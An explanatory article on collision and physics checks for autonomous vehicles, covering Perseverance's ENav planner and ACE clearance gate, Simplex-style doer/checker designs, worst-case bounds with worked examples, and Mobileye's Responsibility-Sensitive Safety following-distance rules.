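# Collision and physics checks on the plans of autonomous vehicles and rovers

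## What a safety gate does, and why delay matters

An autonomous vehicle, such as a car in city traffic or a rover on Mars, moves by making a plan, carrying out a small part of it and planning again. The planner, either software or a person, proposes a trajectory, which is a path and the time at which the vehicle reaches each point on it. In many designs, the plan must pass a check, called a gate, before the vehicle carries it out. The gate predicts where the trajectory would put the vehicle, compares that prediction with a map of known hazards, and accepts, changes or refuses the plan.

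Mars rovers are a good example of a safety gate at work, because nobody is close enough to take over quickly. NASA's Perseverance rover, built and run by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021 and had driven more than 42 km by December 2025. Its onboard self-driving system, AutoNav, includes a path planner called ENav (Enhanced Navigation).

### From a picture to a metre of driving

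*Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020) describes the planning cycle. Stereo cameras photograph the ground, and software turns the image pairs into a height map, a grid centred on the rover with one height for each cell. ENav then generates candidate paths. Perseverance cannot steer while it rolls, so each path consists of one of 14 turns on the spot (including no turn), followed by two three-metre arcs, each chosen from 11 options. This gives 1,694 paths, each reaching about 6 m ahead. ENav ranks them by a score that combines the time spent steering, the tilt and roughness of the ground under the path, and an estimate of the journey left from the end of the path to the goal.

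A highly ranked path can still be unsafe, so a second algorithm, ACE (Approximate Clearance Evaluation), acts as the gate. It checks the paths in order, starting with the best-ranked. At each step along a path, it uses the height map to compute how high and how low each wheel could stand, and from that how far the rover could tilt, how far its suspension could bend and how close the ground could come to its belly. If any of these figures crosses a set limit, ACE rules the path out by giving it an infinite cost. ENav examines more candidates until it reaches a preset threshold, then picks the lowest-cost path that passed. The rover drives only the first metre of that path, or the first 30 degrees of a turn, while the cameras take new pictures, and then the cycle starts again. The far end of the plan mostly serves to keep the rover from driving one safe metre into a dead end.

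The planner ranks the paths before checking them because checking is slow. Abcouwer and colleagues estimate that one ACE evaluation takes 10 to 20 milliseconds on the rover's processor. Checking all 1,694 paths every 25 cm would take more than 22,000 evaluations and over three minutes. If no new path has passed by the time the rover finishes its current move, it has to stop and wait until one does. The engineers call this "overthinking", and they expected about one in five planning cycles to take too long in simulated terrain with many rocks or steep slopes.

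What happens after a refusal depends on the setting that the operators choose for the drive. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, break down the rover's distance up to December 2025 by drive mode. In the standard mode, AVOID_ALL, the rover looks for a way round the obstacle; about 75% of the distance falls here. In GUARDED mode it makes the same assessment but stops when it finds something in its path, and this accounts for well under 1%. In UNGUARDED mode the rover follows the path sent from Earth and ignores the onboard terrain assessment altogether. That is another 23%, or nearly 10 km with no onboard gate against rocks and slopes. (The same paper puts autonomous driving at over 90% of the total. The breakdown only allows that if some of the UNGUARDED distance counts as autonomous.)

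### Why the checker stands apart from the planner

Engineers call this division of labour the doer/checker pattern, and one early form of it is the Simplex architecture. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents Simplex as a way to replace software in running control and radar systems without having to trust the replacement. In one of the paper's anecdotes, a factory's research department had found a better process and proved it on a pilot plant. The line manager would not install it, because the technician who wrote the control program had left and the last attempt to modify the program had stopped the whole line.

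Their solution was to apply the safety requirement to the machine's state rather than to the internals of the new program. They sort the machine's states into three kinds: operational states, in which it does its work; mishap states, which involve damage or injury; and hazardous states, which are neither. The safety margin is the shortest distance between the operational states and the mishap states. For somebody walking near a cliff, it is the distance to the edge. A monitor can watch this margin with very little information about how the new program reaches its decisions.

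Sorting provides a simple example of how a safety gate works. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) imagines a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify, alongside a slow one (bubble sort) that engineers have proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the list, but a small verified component keeps it from adding, deleting or altering any item. When it finishes, a simple pass through the list shows whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program runs out of time, the slow one sorts the list instead. The output is then correct whatever is wrong with the fast program, so only the small parts need to be proved correct. Sha points out that the guarantee would hold even if a person sorting by hand replaced the fast program.

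A gate can therefore be worth having even when nobody can analyse the planner. It also has to stay small, because engineers must verify each refinement to the same standard. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and new, while its secondary controller is based on control laws from the Boeing 747 that have more than 25 years of use behind them. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the older laws can still hold it stable. For cars, *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, proposes a runtime monitor as part of a "small trusted base". That base also includes the low-level control, the actuators and the sensor hardware, whose measurements limit how reliable even a verified check can be.

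In the sorting example, a program can check the result by inspecting the list, but whether a trajectory is safe depends on a prediction about the world. Sha concedes that in physical systems it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct, so he uses a weaker test. The gate rejects any command that might take the system outside the region where the simple controller can recover it, and allows all others, even though they may be incorrect. The guarantee therefore depends on a model of what the vehicle will do next and on the simple controller having a safe action available.

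Perseverance's software shows both a benefit and a limit of separating the planner from the checker. Abcouwer and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from the height map where ACE would find a violation, and used its predictions to rank the paths. On terrain held back from training, the network was right 95.3% of the time. That error rate would be dangerous in a gate, since some of the errors would send the rover onto ground that ACE would have rejected. The network is still useful for ranking, because ACE checks the top-ranked paths and a wrong prediction wastes only computing time. But ENav and ACE use the same height map, so if a rock is missing from it, neither the planner nor the checker can account for that rock.

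### Two errors and a way out

A gate can let through a dangerous plan, which is a false acceptance, or refuse a safe one, which is a false rejection. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by allowing more of the other. A checker that draws a wide margin around every obstacle is simple and rarely passes a bad plan, but it also rejects routes through gaps that the vehicle could have driven through. The rover check that preceded ACE had this problem. In a comparison in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018), it found no route where rocks covered 15 or 20% of the ground, although a planner given perfect information about the terrain always found one.

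False rejections can delay a Mars rover for days, but they are easy to underrate because nothing breaks. Perseverance tracks its position by comparing successive camera images, and small errors add up until, on a long drive, the estimate can be off by as much as 35 m. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), the rover may then end its drive early because hazardous terrain could lie within that uncertainty. It sends a panorama to Earth, where specialists match it against orbital images, and their reply can take a day or more. Vandi Verma, chief engineer of robotics operations for the mission, paraphrases the usual reply as "You’re not lost, you’re safe. Keep going." Since February 2026 the rover has been able to do the matching itself in about two minutes, to within about 25 cm, which should prevent many of these halts without loosening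 any limit on what counts as dangerous ground.

The vehicle also needs a fallback manoeuvre, which is the movement, often a stop, that it carries out when no new plan passes the gate. Bubble sort serves as the fallback in Sha's example, and the 747 control laws do so in the Boeing. A stop is a nearly ideal fallback for a rover on firm ground, because the terrain does not move and the rover can wait until the next day. It is a worse one for a car in a motorway lane, where the surrounding traffic keeps moving and the car cannot simply wait.

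### Checks on Earth and checks on board

A Mars drive goes through checks at two different times, using different information. The first checks happen on Earth, before anyone sends a command. Human rover planners study orbital images and pictures from the rover's last stop, sketch a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 m apart, and mark areas that the rover must stay inside or avoid. They can also test the commands on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the rover and its software. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how engineers did this for two drives in December 2025, for which a generative AI model had chosen the waypoints. They verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables (the spacecraft's reports on its own condition). The stated purpose was to make sure that the instructions were compatible with the flight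 software. Checking compatibility does not detect rocks too small for the orbital camera, and a simulated rover can encounter only the rocks that someone has included in its terrain.

The onboard check happens later and covers less ground, but at closer range. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025), ENav looks for hazards up to 15 m ahead and also considers areas that humans marked beforehand when it chooses a path. So the Earth check sets the overall route, and the onboard check deals with what is in front of the wheels. In UNGUARDED driving, the onboard check doesn't affect the path, so the people on Earth have to be right about the ground in advance.

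### What the delay does to human control

A natural third check would be a person who watches the drive and stops it if something looks wrong. The power to stop or change a movement while it is under way is called an override. Its usefulness depends on the command delay, which is the time from an event at the vehicle until a human's response reaches the vehicle.

Suppose the rover sends a picture with a hazard in it, and someone on Earth spots the hazard instantly and replies with a command to stop. ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* puts the one-way signal time between Earth and Mars at around 4 minutes at the least and around 24 at the most. The picture has to travel one way and the command the other, so the shortest possible delay is between 8 and 48 minutes. Perseverance's top speed is 120 m per hour, according to JPL's *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover ‘Takes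 the Wheel’* (2021), which is 2 m per minute. Before the command arrives the rover has moved

2 m/min × 8 min = 16 m at best, and 2 m/min × 48 min = 96 m at worst.

ENav's view extends about 15 m ahead. At top speed, the rover would reach a rock at the edge of that view in seven and a half minutes, before a stop command from Earth arrived, even when the planets are close together.

These distances can change a little with the signal times and speed used. NASA's *Mars Relay Network* gives signal times of about 3 to 22.4 minutes, so the rover would travel 12 to 90 m during the delay. With the planets at their closest, the command would arrive with about 3 m to spare. The rover also usually drives below its top speed. Maimone and colleagues report an effective rate of about 93 m per hour in AVOID_ALL mode, which gives 12 to 74 m with ESA's signal times. Even with these figures, a human supervisor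 could act soon enough for at most a small part of the time.

The calculation also understates the delay, because the rover and Earth are not always in contact. NASA's *Speaking Percy's Language* explains that commands can go out only in reserved time on one of the large antennas of the Deep Space Network, which must point at Mars just as the rover wakes and turns its own antenna towards Earth for the day's instructions. JPL describes this as a routine of each Martian morning. Nearly all the science data comes back through orbiters that pass overhead a few times a day, and the rover has no line of sight to Earth for about 12 hours of every day. A picture taken in the middle of a drive may have to wait for an orbiter, and the reply would ordinarily wait for the next morning. Even 48 minutes of signal time is small compared with that wait. The drive of 10 December 2025 covered 246 m in two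 and a half hours, so on an ordinary schedule it was over before anyone could have answered its first picture.

A rover's movement therefore has to be justified before the wheels turn. Signals reach a car much faster, but danger also develops much faster. Engineers disagree about what the justification should be. Some want a worst-case bound, a limit that holds for every value the model allows, however unlikely. Others would accept a plan if the computed probability of a collision stays below a stated number, because a worst-case bound may leave the vehicle with no permitted move. Developers of learned planners argue that millions of kilometres of driving with few crashes are better evidence than a proof about a simplified model. Mission teams have long relied on human review, in which people who know the vehicle and the terrain examine the plan before approving it.

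## The case for worst-case bounds on a rover

*Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* argues that ACE, the safety check in Perseverance's path planner, should use a worst-case bound because nobody can repair a rover on Mars. ACE must avoid accepting unsafe paths, because a single collision can end the mission, even if it then rejects some safe paths and makes the drive longer and slower. It should therefore reject a path if the model allows any position of the wheels, however unlikely, in which the rover would tilt too far or scrape its belly.

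A gate that refused every path would meet this standard, but the rover could never drive. The engineers therefore try to make the bound as tight as they can without losing the guarantee. Refusals can also add some danger. Abcouwer and colleagues warn that each time the rover has to stop and search for a path, it wears its wheels and brakes and increases the risk to the mission. Brake wear has since become a practical concern. Maimone and colleagues report that when JPL requalified Perseverance for a longer life, the team found that the rover was using its brakes much more than originally modeled. They don't say how much of the extra use came from planning stops.

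### Why the older planner ran out of paths

Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity drove with an older planner called GESTALT. It treats the rover as a single point on the map and widens every obstacle by the rover's radius. If the point stays outside the widened obstacles, no part of the rover can touch a real obstacle.

This is simple and safe, but even small rocks block large areas of the map. For a rover with a radius of 1.25 m, a rock 0.4 m across blocks a circle 2.9 m across, more than 50 times the rock's area. The rover may pass between two rocks only if they are at least 2.5 m apart. GESTALT also cannot let the rover straddle a rock, even one much lower than the rover's belly.

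GESTALT adds to the problem by scoring each patch of terrain with a fitted flat plane, without computing the clearance under the rover's belly. On curved ground, a rover placed on the fitted plane appears to have more clearance than it does. To compensate, engineers gave heavy weights to roughness and to steps in height between neighbouring cells, and tuned those weights until the rover was safe on the worst terrain. But the same weights are much stricter than they need to be on nearly flat ground, where the rover does most of its driving.

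As a result, GESTALT often failed to find a path when rocks covered 10% of the ground. Surveys from orbit suggested that rocks would cover 15–20% of the ground in Jezero Crater, more than at any earlier rover's landing site. With GESTALT's check, Perseverance would have depended on human drivers for much of its route.

*MLNav* (Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2022) compares Curiosity with Perseverance and reports that Curiosity had driven only about 6.4% of its distance autonomously. GESTALT's caution was one reason that earlier rovers drove themselves so little. The Robot Report quotes a member of the Perseverance team on another, which was that small, sharp rocks were making holes in Curiosity's wheels and its self-driving software did not avoid them. A worst-case bound covers only the kinds of damage that its designers put into the model, so the same software could be too cautious about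 large rocks and not cautious enough about small ones.

### How ACE finds the worst case

To predict exactly how a six-wheeled rover will settle on rough ground, a computer has to adjust the position of the body and suspension repeatedly until all the wheels touch the surface. Engineers on Earth do this before they send a drive, but the rover's own processor is too slow to do it for every position on every candidate path. ACE replaces the exact answer with a range that should contain it. For each position and heading along a path, it takes four steps:

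1. It draws a box on the map for each wheel, large enough to include every spot where that wheel could stand, whatever the tilt of the body and the angles of the suspension.
2. It finds the lowest and the highest ground in each box.
3. It puts these heights through the equations of the suspension, which gives a lowest and a highest value for the roll, the pitch, the suspension angles and the height of the body.
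4. It compares the worst value of each with a limit. It also tests the belly clearance and the "wheel drop", which is the difference between the highest and the lowest ground in a wheel's box.

The third step follows the rover's suspension from the wheels to the body. On each side, the middle and rear wheels hang from a small pivoting link, the bogie. The bogie and the front wheel hang from a larger link, the rocker. The heights of the middle and rear wheels determine the height of the bogie's pivot, which, together with the height of the front wheel, determines the rocker's position. A mechanism across the body connects the two rockers, so when one turns up relative to the body, the other turns down by the same amount. From the ranges for both rockers, ACE can calculate the ranges for the body and the belly.

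The ground in a box can have any height between its lowest and highest point, so there are infinitely many combinations of wheel heights. ACE can ignore almost all of them because of the form of the equations. Each link's angle is

angle = φ + sin⁻¹((z₁ − z₂) / l),

where z₁ and z₂ are the heights of its two supports, l is the distance between those supports, and φ is a constant that depends on the link's shape. The inverse sine only ever rises as its input rises. Increasing z₁ therefore always increases the angle, and increasing z₂ always reduces it. The largest angle must occur with z₁ at its maximum and z₂ at its minimum, and no combination in between can exceed it. With three wheels on a side, each either as high or as low as it can be, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 extreme combinations to consider.

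One of the equations, which gives the height of a joint, has a turning point where it switches between rising and falling. If the suspension could reach that point, the extremes would no longer be enough. On Perseverance the point lies outside the suspension's physical range of motion, so the shortcut still holds.

To keep the calculation short, the engineers also accepted two shortcuts that can only make the bounds more pessimistic. When ACE computes the limit on the bogie angle, it can treat a rear wheel as being at its highest and its lowest at the same time. To compute the clearance, ACE subtracts the height of the highest ground under the belly from the height of the belly's lowest point, even if that point is not directly above that ground.

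### A simplified example

As an example, a rover much simpler than Perseverance might have one front wheel and one rear wheel, 2 m apart, and a belly 0.60 m above the midpoint of the line between them. This example ignores the few millimetres of height that the belly loses when the rover tilts. The ground is between 0 and 0.30 m high in the front wheel's box and between −0.05 and 0.05 m high in the rear wheel's box.

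The pitch is steepest when the front wheel is as high as possible and the rear wheel as low as possible:

sin⁻¹((0.30 − (−0.05)) / 2) = sin⁻¹(0.175) ≈ 10°.

The belly is lowest when both wheels are as low as possible:

(0 + (−0.05)) / 2 + 0.60 = 0.575 m.

If a rock 0.40 m high lies midway between the wheels, at least 0.575 − 0.40 = 0.175 m of clearance remains above it. The worst pitch and the worst clearance come from different wheel positions, so the two can never occur together. ACE requires each to be within its own limit and doesn't have to predict which will occur.

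Whether the gate accepts this position depends on limits that people choose. Maimone and colleagues report that Perseverance's team raised the rover's tilt limit for the climb to the crater rim. If the toy rover's operators allowed a tilt of 20° and required 0.20 m of clearance, the position would pass easily on tilt but fail on clearance by 2.5 cm. If the front wheel would actually have come to rest at 0.15 m and the rear wheel at 0 m, the clearance would have been 0.275 m, and the refusal would have been a false rejection. The operators could get such a path accepted by requiring less clearance, but they would then rely on their own judgement of how close to a rock the rover can safely go.

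### What the tests showed

The developers first tested ACE in simulation, where they could give it a perfect map of the ground. They placed a rover on simple curved surfaces, drove a Curiosity-sized one over a 0.2 m bump in three different ways, and drove a smaller one across a model of Jezero with rocks on 10% of the surface. The rover's true tilt, suspension angles and clearance stayed within ACE's ranges every time.

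Some of ACE's ranges were wide. At one moment in the Jezero simulation, its worst-case pitch was about 10° when the real pitch was about 1°. This typically happened because a large rock lay inside a wheel's box but the wheel didn't run over it. The ranges are exact on perfectly flat ground and widen only as the terrain becomes rougher. GESTALT's fixed weights could not adapt in this way.

ACE's ranges were less reliable in tests with real cameras. The team drove Athena, a test rover about the size of Spirit and Opportunity, for a total of 130 m on slopes in JPL's Mars Yard, an outdoor test area. All the measured values were within ACE's ranges in 98.74% of the samples. In the rest, pitch was outside its range by up to 3.2° and clearance by up to 12 mm. These were prediction errors, not collisions, but they mean the ranges weren't true worst-case bounds.

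The team traced the failures to errors in the height map and added a margin above the highest and below the lowest ground in each box. With a 5 mm margin, 99.70% of the samples were within the ranges; with 10 mm, 99.95%; and with 15 mm, all of them. In the simplified example, a 15 mm margin would loosen the bounds only modestly, raising the worst pitch to about 11° and reducing the guaranteed clearance to 0.16 m. The evidence that 15 mm is enough is limited, because the result comes from the same 130 m of driving in which the team had found the errors, and different ground or lighting could produce a larger error.

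A longer campaign used Scarecrow, a rover with nearly the same suspension as Perseverance and about a third of its mass. Scarecrow therefore weighs roughly as much on Earth as Perseverance does on Mars. Over 42 days, the team drove it on slopes of up to 30° and through rocks covering 15% of the ground. They improved the software until they were confident that the rover could drive about 40 m through the rocks without hitting its belly. Most of this evidence is qualitative, because the team kept revising the software, rain and other users altered the test yard, and the clearance under the belly was hard to measure directly.

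Scarecrow's suspension angles also occasionally fell outside ACE's ranges. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* reports simulations that help explain why. When ACE ran on a perfect height map, the ranges always held. When the engineers added realistic camera errors, failures appeared with about the same frequency and size as in the yard. Part of the error arose because the mapping software averages the measured points in each cell, which flattens the top of a sharp rock. Errors in the sensors that measure the suspension angles also contributed. ACE's mathematics was therefore sound, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the map and the size of the margin. Wheel slip and soft soil need a separate allowance.

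The last test measured how many false rejections ACE avoids. The team generated 80 flat terrains, 20 for each of four levels of rock cover, and gave a Curiosity-sized rover a goal 20 m away. Three planners differed only in their collision check. One used a version of GESTALT, one used ACE, and one used the exact settling calculation, which would be too slow for a real rover.

| Ground covered by rocks | GESTALT variant | ACE | Exact calculation |
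|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | reached the goal in 40% of runs; paths 33% longer than a straight line | at least 95%; almost straight | 100%; almost straight |
| 15% | 0% | at least 95%; 12% longer | 100%; almost straight |
| 20% | 0% | much lower success; 33% longer | 100%; 3% longer |

With 20 terrains at each level, "at least 95%" means no more than one failure. The team reimplemented the GESTALT variant because it could not easily move the flight software into the test, so the exact size of the variant's disadvantage is uncertain. The comparison with the exact calculation doesn't depend on GESTALT. In that comparison, ACE's caution had very little effect up to 10% rock cover, but it caused a small detour at 15% and many unnecessary failures at 20%. The developers thought this acceptable for Jezero, where rocks typically cover less than 15% of the ground and the rover can almost always go around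 the denser patches.

### Ranking many paths and checking a few

ENav runs ACE down its ranked list of 1,694 paths, starting with the best, and usually checks only a few of them. ACE does one evaluation every 25 cm, so a 6 m path takes 24. In its standard setting, ENav continues to about 275 evaluations even after finding a path that passes, because that path might come very close to a limit and a slightly lower-ranked one might leave more margin. Those evaluations cover about 11 complete paths, less than 1% of the candidates, and take three to four seconds.

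MLNav, an experimental extension of ENav, uses the neural network described earlier to move paths to the top of the list if they will probably pass ACE. In simulations on difficult terrain, with slopes above 15° or rocks on more than 7% of the ground, it reduced the share of planning cycles that went over the budget from 20% to 7.1%. When the rover could also take the first path that passed, the average number of ACE evaluations fell from 377 to 90, which is fewer than it takes to check four complete paths. Daftry and colleagues estimate that this would cut ACE's time from 4.5 to 1.1 seconds per cycle.

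ACE could reject plans throughout the simulated drives. All the failed drives timed out or reached a dead end, and none failed because the rover violated a safety limit. The paper presents the absence of safety failures as its most important result.

The veto also limits what better ranking can achieve. On difficult terrain the rover reached its goal in 69.9% of runs with ordinary ENav and in 72.5% with MLNav, a difference within the margin of error. With a better order the rover finds a passable path sooner, but ACE still rejects the same paths. The success rate rose to 78.8% when the engineers used the saved time for a more varied set of paths, with short, medium and long arcs. Planning 9 m ahead instead of 6 m reduced it to 59.9%, possibly because the camera's height estimates are poor at that distance.

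The team also replayed two of Perseverance's early drives in the simulator, using terrain reconstructed from the rover's own pictures. In the first, operators had deliberately placed the goal behind a rock. The second ended with a climb past large rocks and exposed bedrock. The average number of ACE evaluations fell from 284 to 43 on one drive and from 271 to 28 on the other, although the team had trained the network only on artificial terrain from before the landing. Both drives count as easy by the study's definition, and ordinary ENav completed them too. It's unclear how much time the rover would save, because the team ran the network on a newer processor, where each prediction took 125 milliseconds. Abcouwer and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit disappears if the ranking takes as long as the checks it replaces.

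### Perseverance's driving record

On 11 October 2026, Perseverance reached 45.22 km and passed Opportunity's 45.16 km, the longest distance that any vehicle had driven on another world. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026) notes that Opportunity needed almost 15 years for this and Perseverance five and a half, though Opportunity had to run on solar power. (Published totals do not all use the same count. Maimone and colleagues add up commanded distance and arrive at 42.3 km by December 2025, whereas NASA (2026) has the rover completing a marathon, 42.195 km, on 14 June 2026.)

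The daily records show the effect of autonomy more clearly. Opportunity's longest one-day drive was 219 m, in 2005, and its longest autonomous distance in one day was 109 m, according to Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). Perseverance drove 331.74 m autonomously in one day in April 2023. On 19 June 2025 it drove 411.7 m, of which 403 m were in AVOID_ALL, the mode in which the rover finds its own way round obstacles. That drive took about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). NASA estimates that Perseverance crossed Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field about half a kilometre wide, in roughly a third of the time another NASA rover would have taken.

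ACE accounts for only part of Perseverance's improvement over earlier rovers. Perseverance also has a fast co-processor for its images, which lets it run the self-driving software almost continuously as it drives. In Geo News' *Nasa's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars* (2026), Steven Lee, the mission's project manager, contrasts this with earlier rovers, which had to pause for computation before each segment. A less conservative check would have helped those rovers find more routes, but they would still have stopped to compute them.

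Lee also says that 90% of the rover's drives are autonomous. The corresponding figure for distance seems to be based on a loose meaning of "autonomous". IFLScience's *Sol 1540 NASA Releases Video of Perseverance Rover's Record-Breaking Drive on Mars* quotes a technical paper on ENav that gives 90% as the share of distance on which the rover "used ENav to evaluate the terrain", so the figure can include some UNGUARDED driving, in which the gate cannot change the path. Human drivers took over on some of the hardest ground. Daftry and colleagues wrote in 2022 that ENav was still far behind human drivers on complex terrain and often missed paths that existed.

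Lee says the rover's hardware is in excellent shape after all this driving, which is encouraging but doesn't replace the argument for a bound. Perseverance had driven about 32 km in AVOID_ALL mode by December 2025. Even if it had no collisions over that distance, a standard statistical estimate (with 95% confidence, assuming a constant risk per kilometre) would only rule out rates above about one collision every 11 km. A mission with one irreplaceable vehicle could not accept a rate anywhere near that high, especially since JPL has requalified the rover's motors for a total of 100 km. Supporters of worst-case bounds can reasonably argue that a single rover will never drive far enough to produce a convincing safety record.

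### Checking a path without looking for another

A rover can also have an onboard gate without an onboard planner. The European Space Agency's Rosalind Franklin rover has a mode called CheckPath, in which people on Earth command the path and the rover assesses it on board. The closest equivalent is Perseverance's GUARDED mode, in which the rover stops at an obstacle instead of going around it.

One advantage of this arrangement is that the rover goes only where a person has chosen to send it. Another is that it has one path to check instead of a long list. At ACE's speed on Perseverance, the 24 evaluations for a 6 m path would take about 0.3 seconds. But a false rejection is more disruptive. A rover that can search for another path may only have to drive a few extra metres, while one that can only check has to stop and may wait until the next day for new instructions. A very cautious bound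 is therefore a bigger problem in CheckPath than in AVOID_ALL, unless the people drawing the path leave generous room around every rock.

Perseverance's operators have rarely chosen this trade-off. Up to December 2025, they had used GUARDED mode for only 257 m, compared with almost 32 km in AVOID_ALL. The simpler GUARDED mode was no faster, as both modes averaged a little over 90 m per hour. CheckPath has not yet been used on Mars because Rosalind Franklin is due to land in 2030, according to Favaro, Balme and colleagues (2026).

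## The case for worst-case bounds on the road

ACE can calculate the worst position of a rover's wheels because the ground doesn't move. On a road, most dangerous obstacles are vehicles and people, which can change speed or direction while the car carries out its plan. A worst-case bound for a car has to cover those changes too.

If the bound covered everything other drivers are physically able to do, no plan would pass. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car surrounded by other cars on a multi-lane road. Any of them could swerve into it, and the car in the middle can do nothing to rule this out. A check that rejected every plan leading to such a position would keep the car from driving in traffic.

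Engineers who want a worst-case bound on the road therefore assume that other road users behave reasonably, or at least legally, and require the plan to be safe whatever they do within these limits. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, turned this idea into a set of minimum distances called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Researchers at the Technical University of Munich instead compute every position that other road users could legally reach, and keep the car out of all of them.

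### The safe following distance

The simplest case in RSS is one car following another in a single lane. The rear car should stay far enough back to stop in time even if the front car brakes hard without warning. The calculation needs the speeds of the two cars, v_r for the rear and v_f for the front, and four assumptions:

- ρ, the time the rear car takes to respond;
- a, the highest acceleration of the rear car during that time;
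- b_own, the braking that the rear car will at least achieve afterwards;
- b_lead, the hardest braking of the front car.

In the worst case, the rear car is still accelerating when the front car starts to brake. During the response time it covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. A car braking at a constant rate b from speed v needs v²/(2b) to stop, so the rear car travels another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_own). The front car travels v_f²/(2b_lead) before it stops. The gap has to make up the difference:

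d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_own) − v_f²/(2b_lead),

or zero if the result is negative.

Comparing where the two cars stop is enough to tell whether they collide. Under RSS, the front car may brake harder than the rear car, so once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until both have stopped. The gap may grow at first if the front car starts out faster, but after that it only shrinks, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

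Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 s, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second and then brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². Then:

- while responding, the rear car covers 20 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 1² = 21 m and reaches 22 m/s;
- it then needs 22²/(2 × 4) = 60.5 m to stop;
- the front car needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop.

The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m, or about 2.8 seconds of driving. If the rear car can only count on braking at 3 m/s², which is 1 m/s² less, its braking distance rises to 22²/(2 × 3) = 80.7 m and the safe distance to 76.7 m, an increase of about 20 m. RSS allows different values for wet or icy roads, and the safe distance depends heavily on choosing them correctly.

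The front car's braking is harder to pin down because the rear car cannot determine what brakes the front car has. If the front car in the first example braked at 10 m/s², it would stop in 20 m instead of 25 m. In the worst case, the gap would then be 5 m too short, and the rear car would hit the front car at about 6 m/s. A designer can prevent this by assuming that the front car brakes harder, but this requires a larger gap. If the formula assumes that the front car can stop instantly, the safe distance becomes 81.5 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this extreme assumption because traffic could not flow normally.

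### What the car must do when the gap is too short

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous as soon as the gap is shorter than the safe distance, and the rear car must then follow a "proper response". During the response time, it may do anything within its acceleration limit. After that, it must brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped and the gap is still too short, it must stay stopped.

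The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works by induction. A collision can only happen after the gap has become dangerous, and when the gap first becomes dangerous, it is still just long enough for the rear car to respond and stop. The proper response therefore ends without a collision, with the rear car either at a safe distance or at a standstill. The same argument then applies to every later dangerous moment, so the car never has to predict traffic further ahead than one braking manoeuvre.

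On a road with several lanes, RSS adds a safe sideways distance, which the car calculates in a similar way. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both along the lane and across it, so RSS counts a situation as dangerous only when both distances are too short. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Two cars in the same lane are already too close sideways, so the rear car must brake if the gap between them becomes too short. When cars are side by side, they are already too close lengthwise, so they must stop moving sideways if they drift together. When a driver cuts in, the sideways distance also becomes unsafe last, so that driver must stop moving sideways.

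If a driver fails to respond properly, RSS still requires the other car to try to avoid the crash, provided it can get out of the way without breaking its duties to anyone else. The car plans this evasive manoeuvre by assuming that that driver will keep the same acceleration. Because this is a single prediction and not a worst-case bound, the manoeuvre is not guaranteed to work.

For oncoming cars in the same lane, the safe distance is the sum of both stopping distances. With the figures from the first example, each car needs 81.5 m to stop, so the safe distance is 163 m. Under RSS, the car on the wrong side of the road is expected to brake harder than the other.

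A car in traffic has to apply these rules to many neighbours at once. It can work out the limit each neighbour places on its acceleration and obey the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules so that this would work. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, that could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front. The software would then have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes much more computing.

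### Causing a crash and being in one

RSS guarantees that the car will not cause a crash, though somebody may still run into it while it waits at a red light. Its developers based it on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They reduced this duty to five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. If every road user followed the formal version of these rules, and the assumptions about braking and acceleration held, there would be no collisions.

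A passenger might reasonably want more than a guarantee about fault. But a computer can check that guarantee for a single plan before the car carries out the plan, whereas a crash rate can only be measured after a very long time on the road.

The guarantee's weak point is that it depends on which assumptions count as "reasonable". Assuming that the front car brakes less hard makes the autonomous car more useful but weakens the guarantee, and engineers can't settle that trade-off by mathematics. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published a standard, IEEE 2846, which lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model must include. It doesn't set numerical values, so two cars could both follow the standard and keep quite different distances.

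### A proof checked by machine

People can overlook a case when they check a proof by hand. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) therefore translates part of RSS into the language of KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems in which a machine moves continuously between a computer's decisions.

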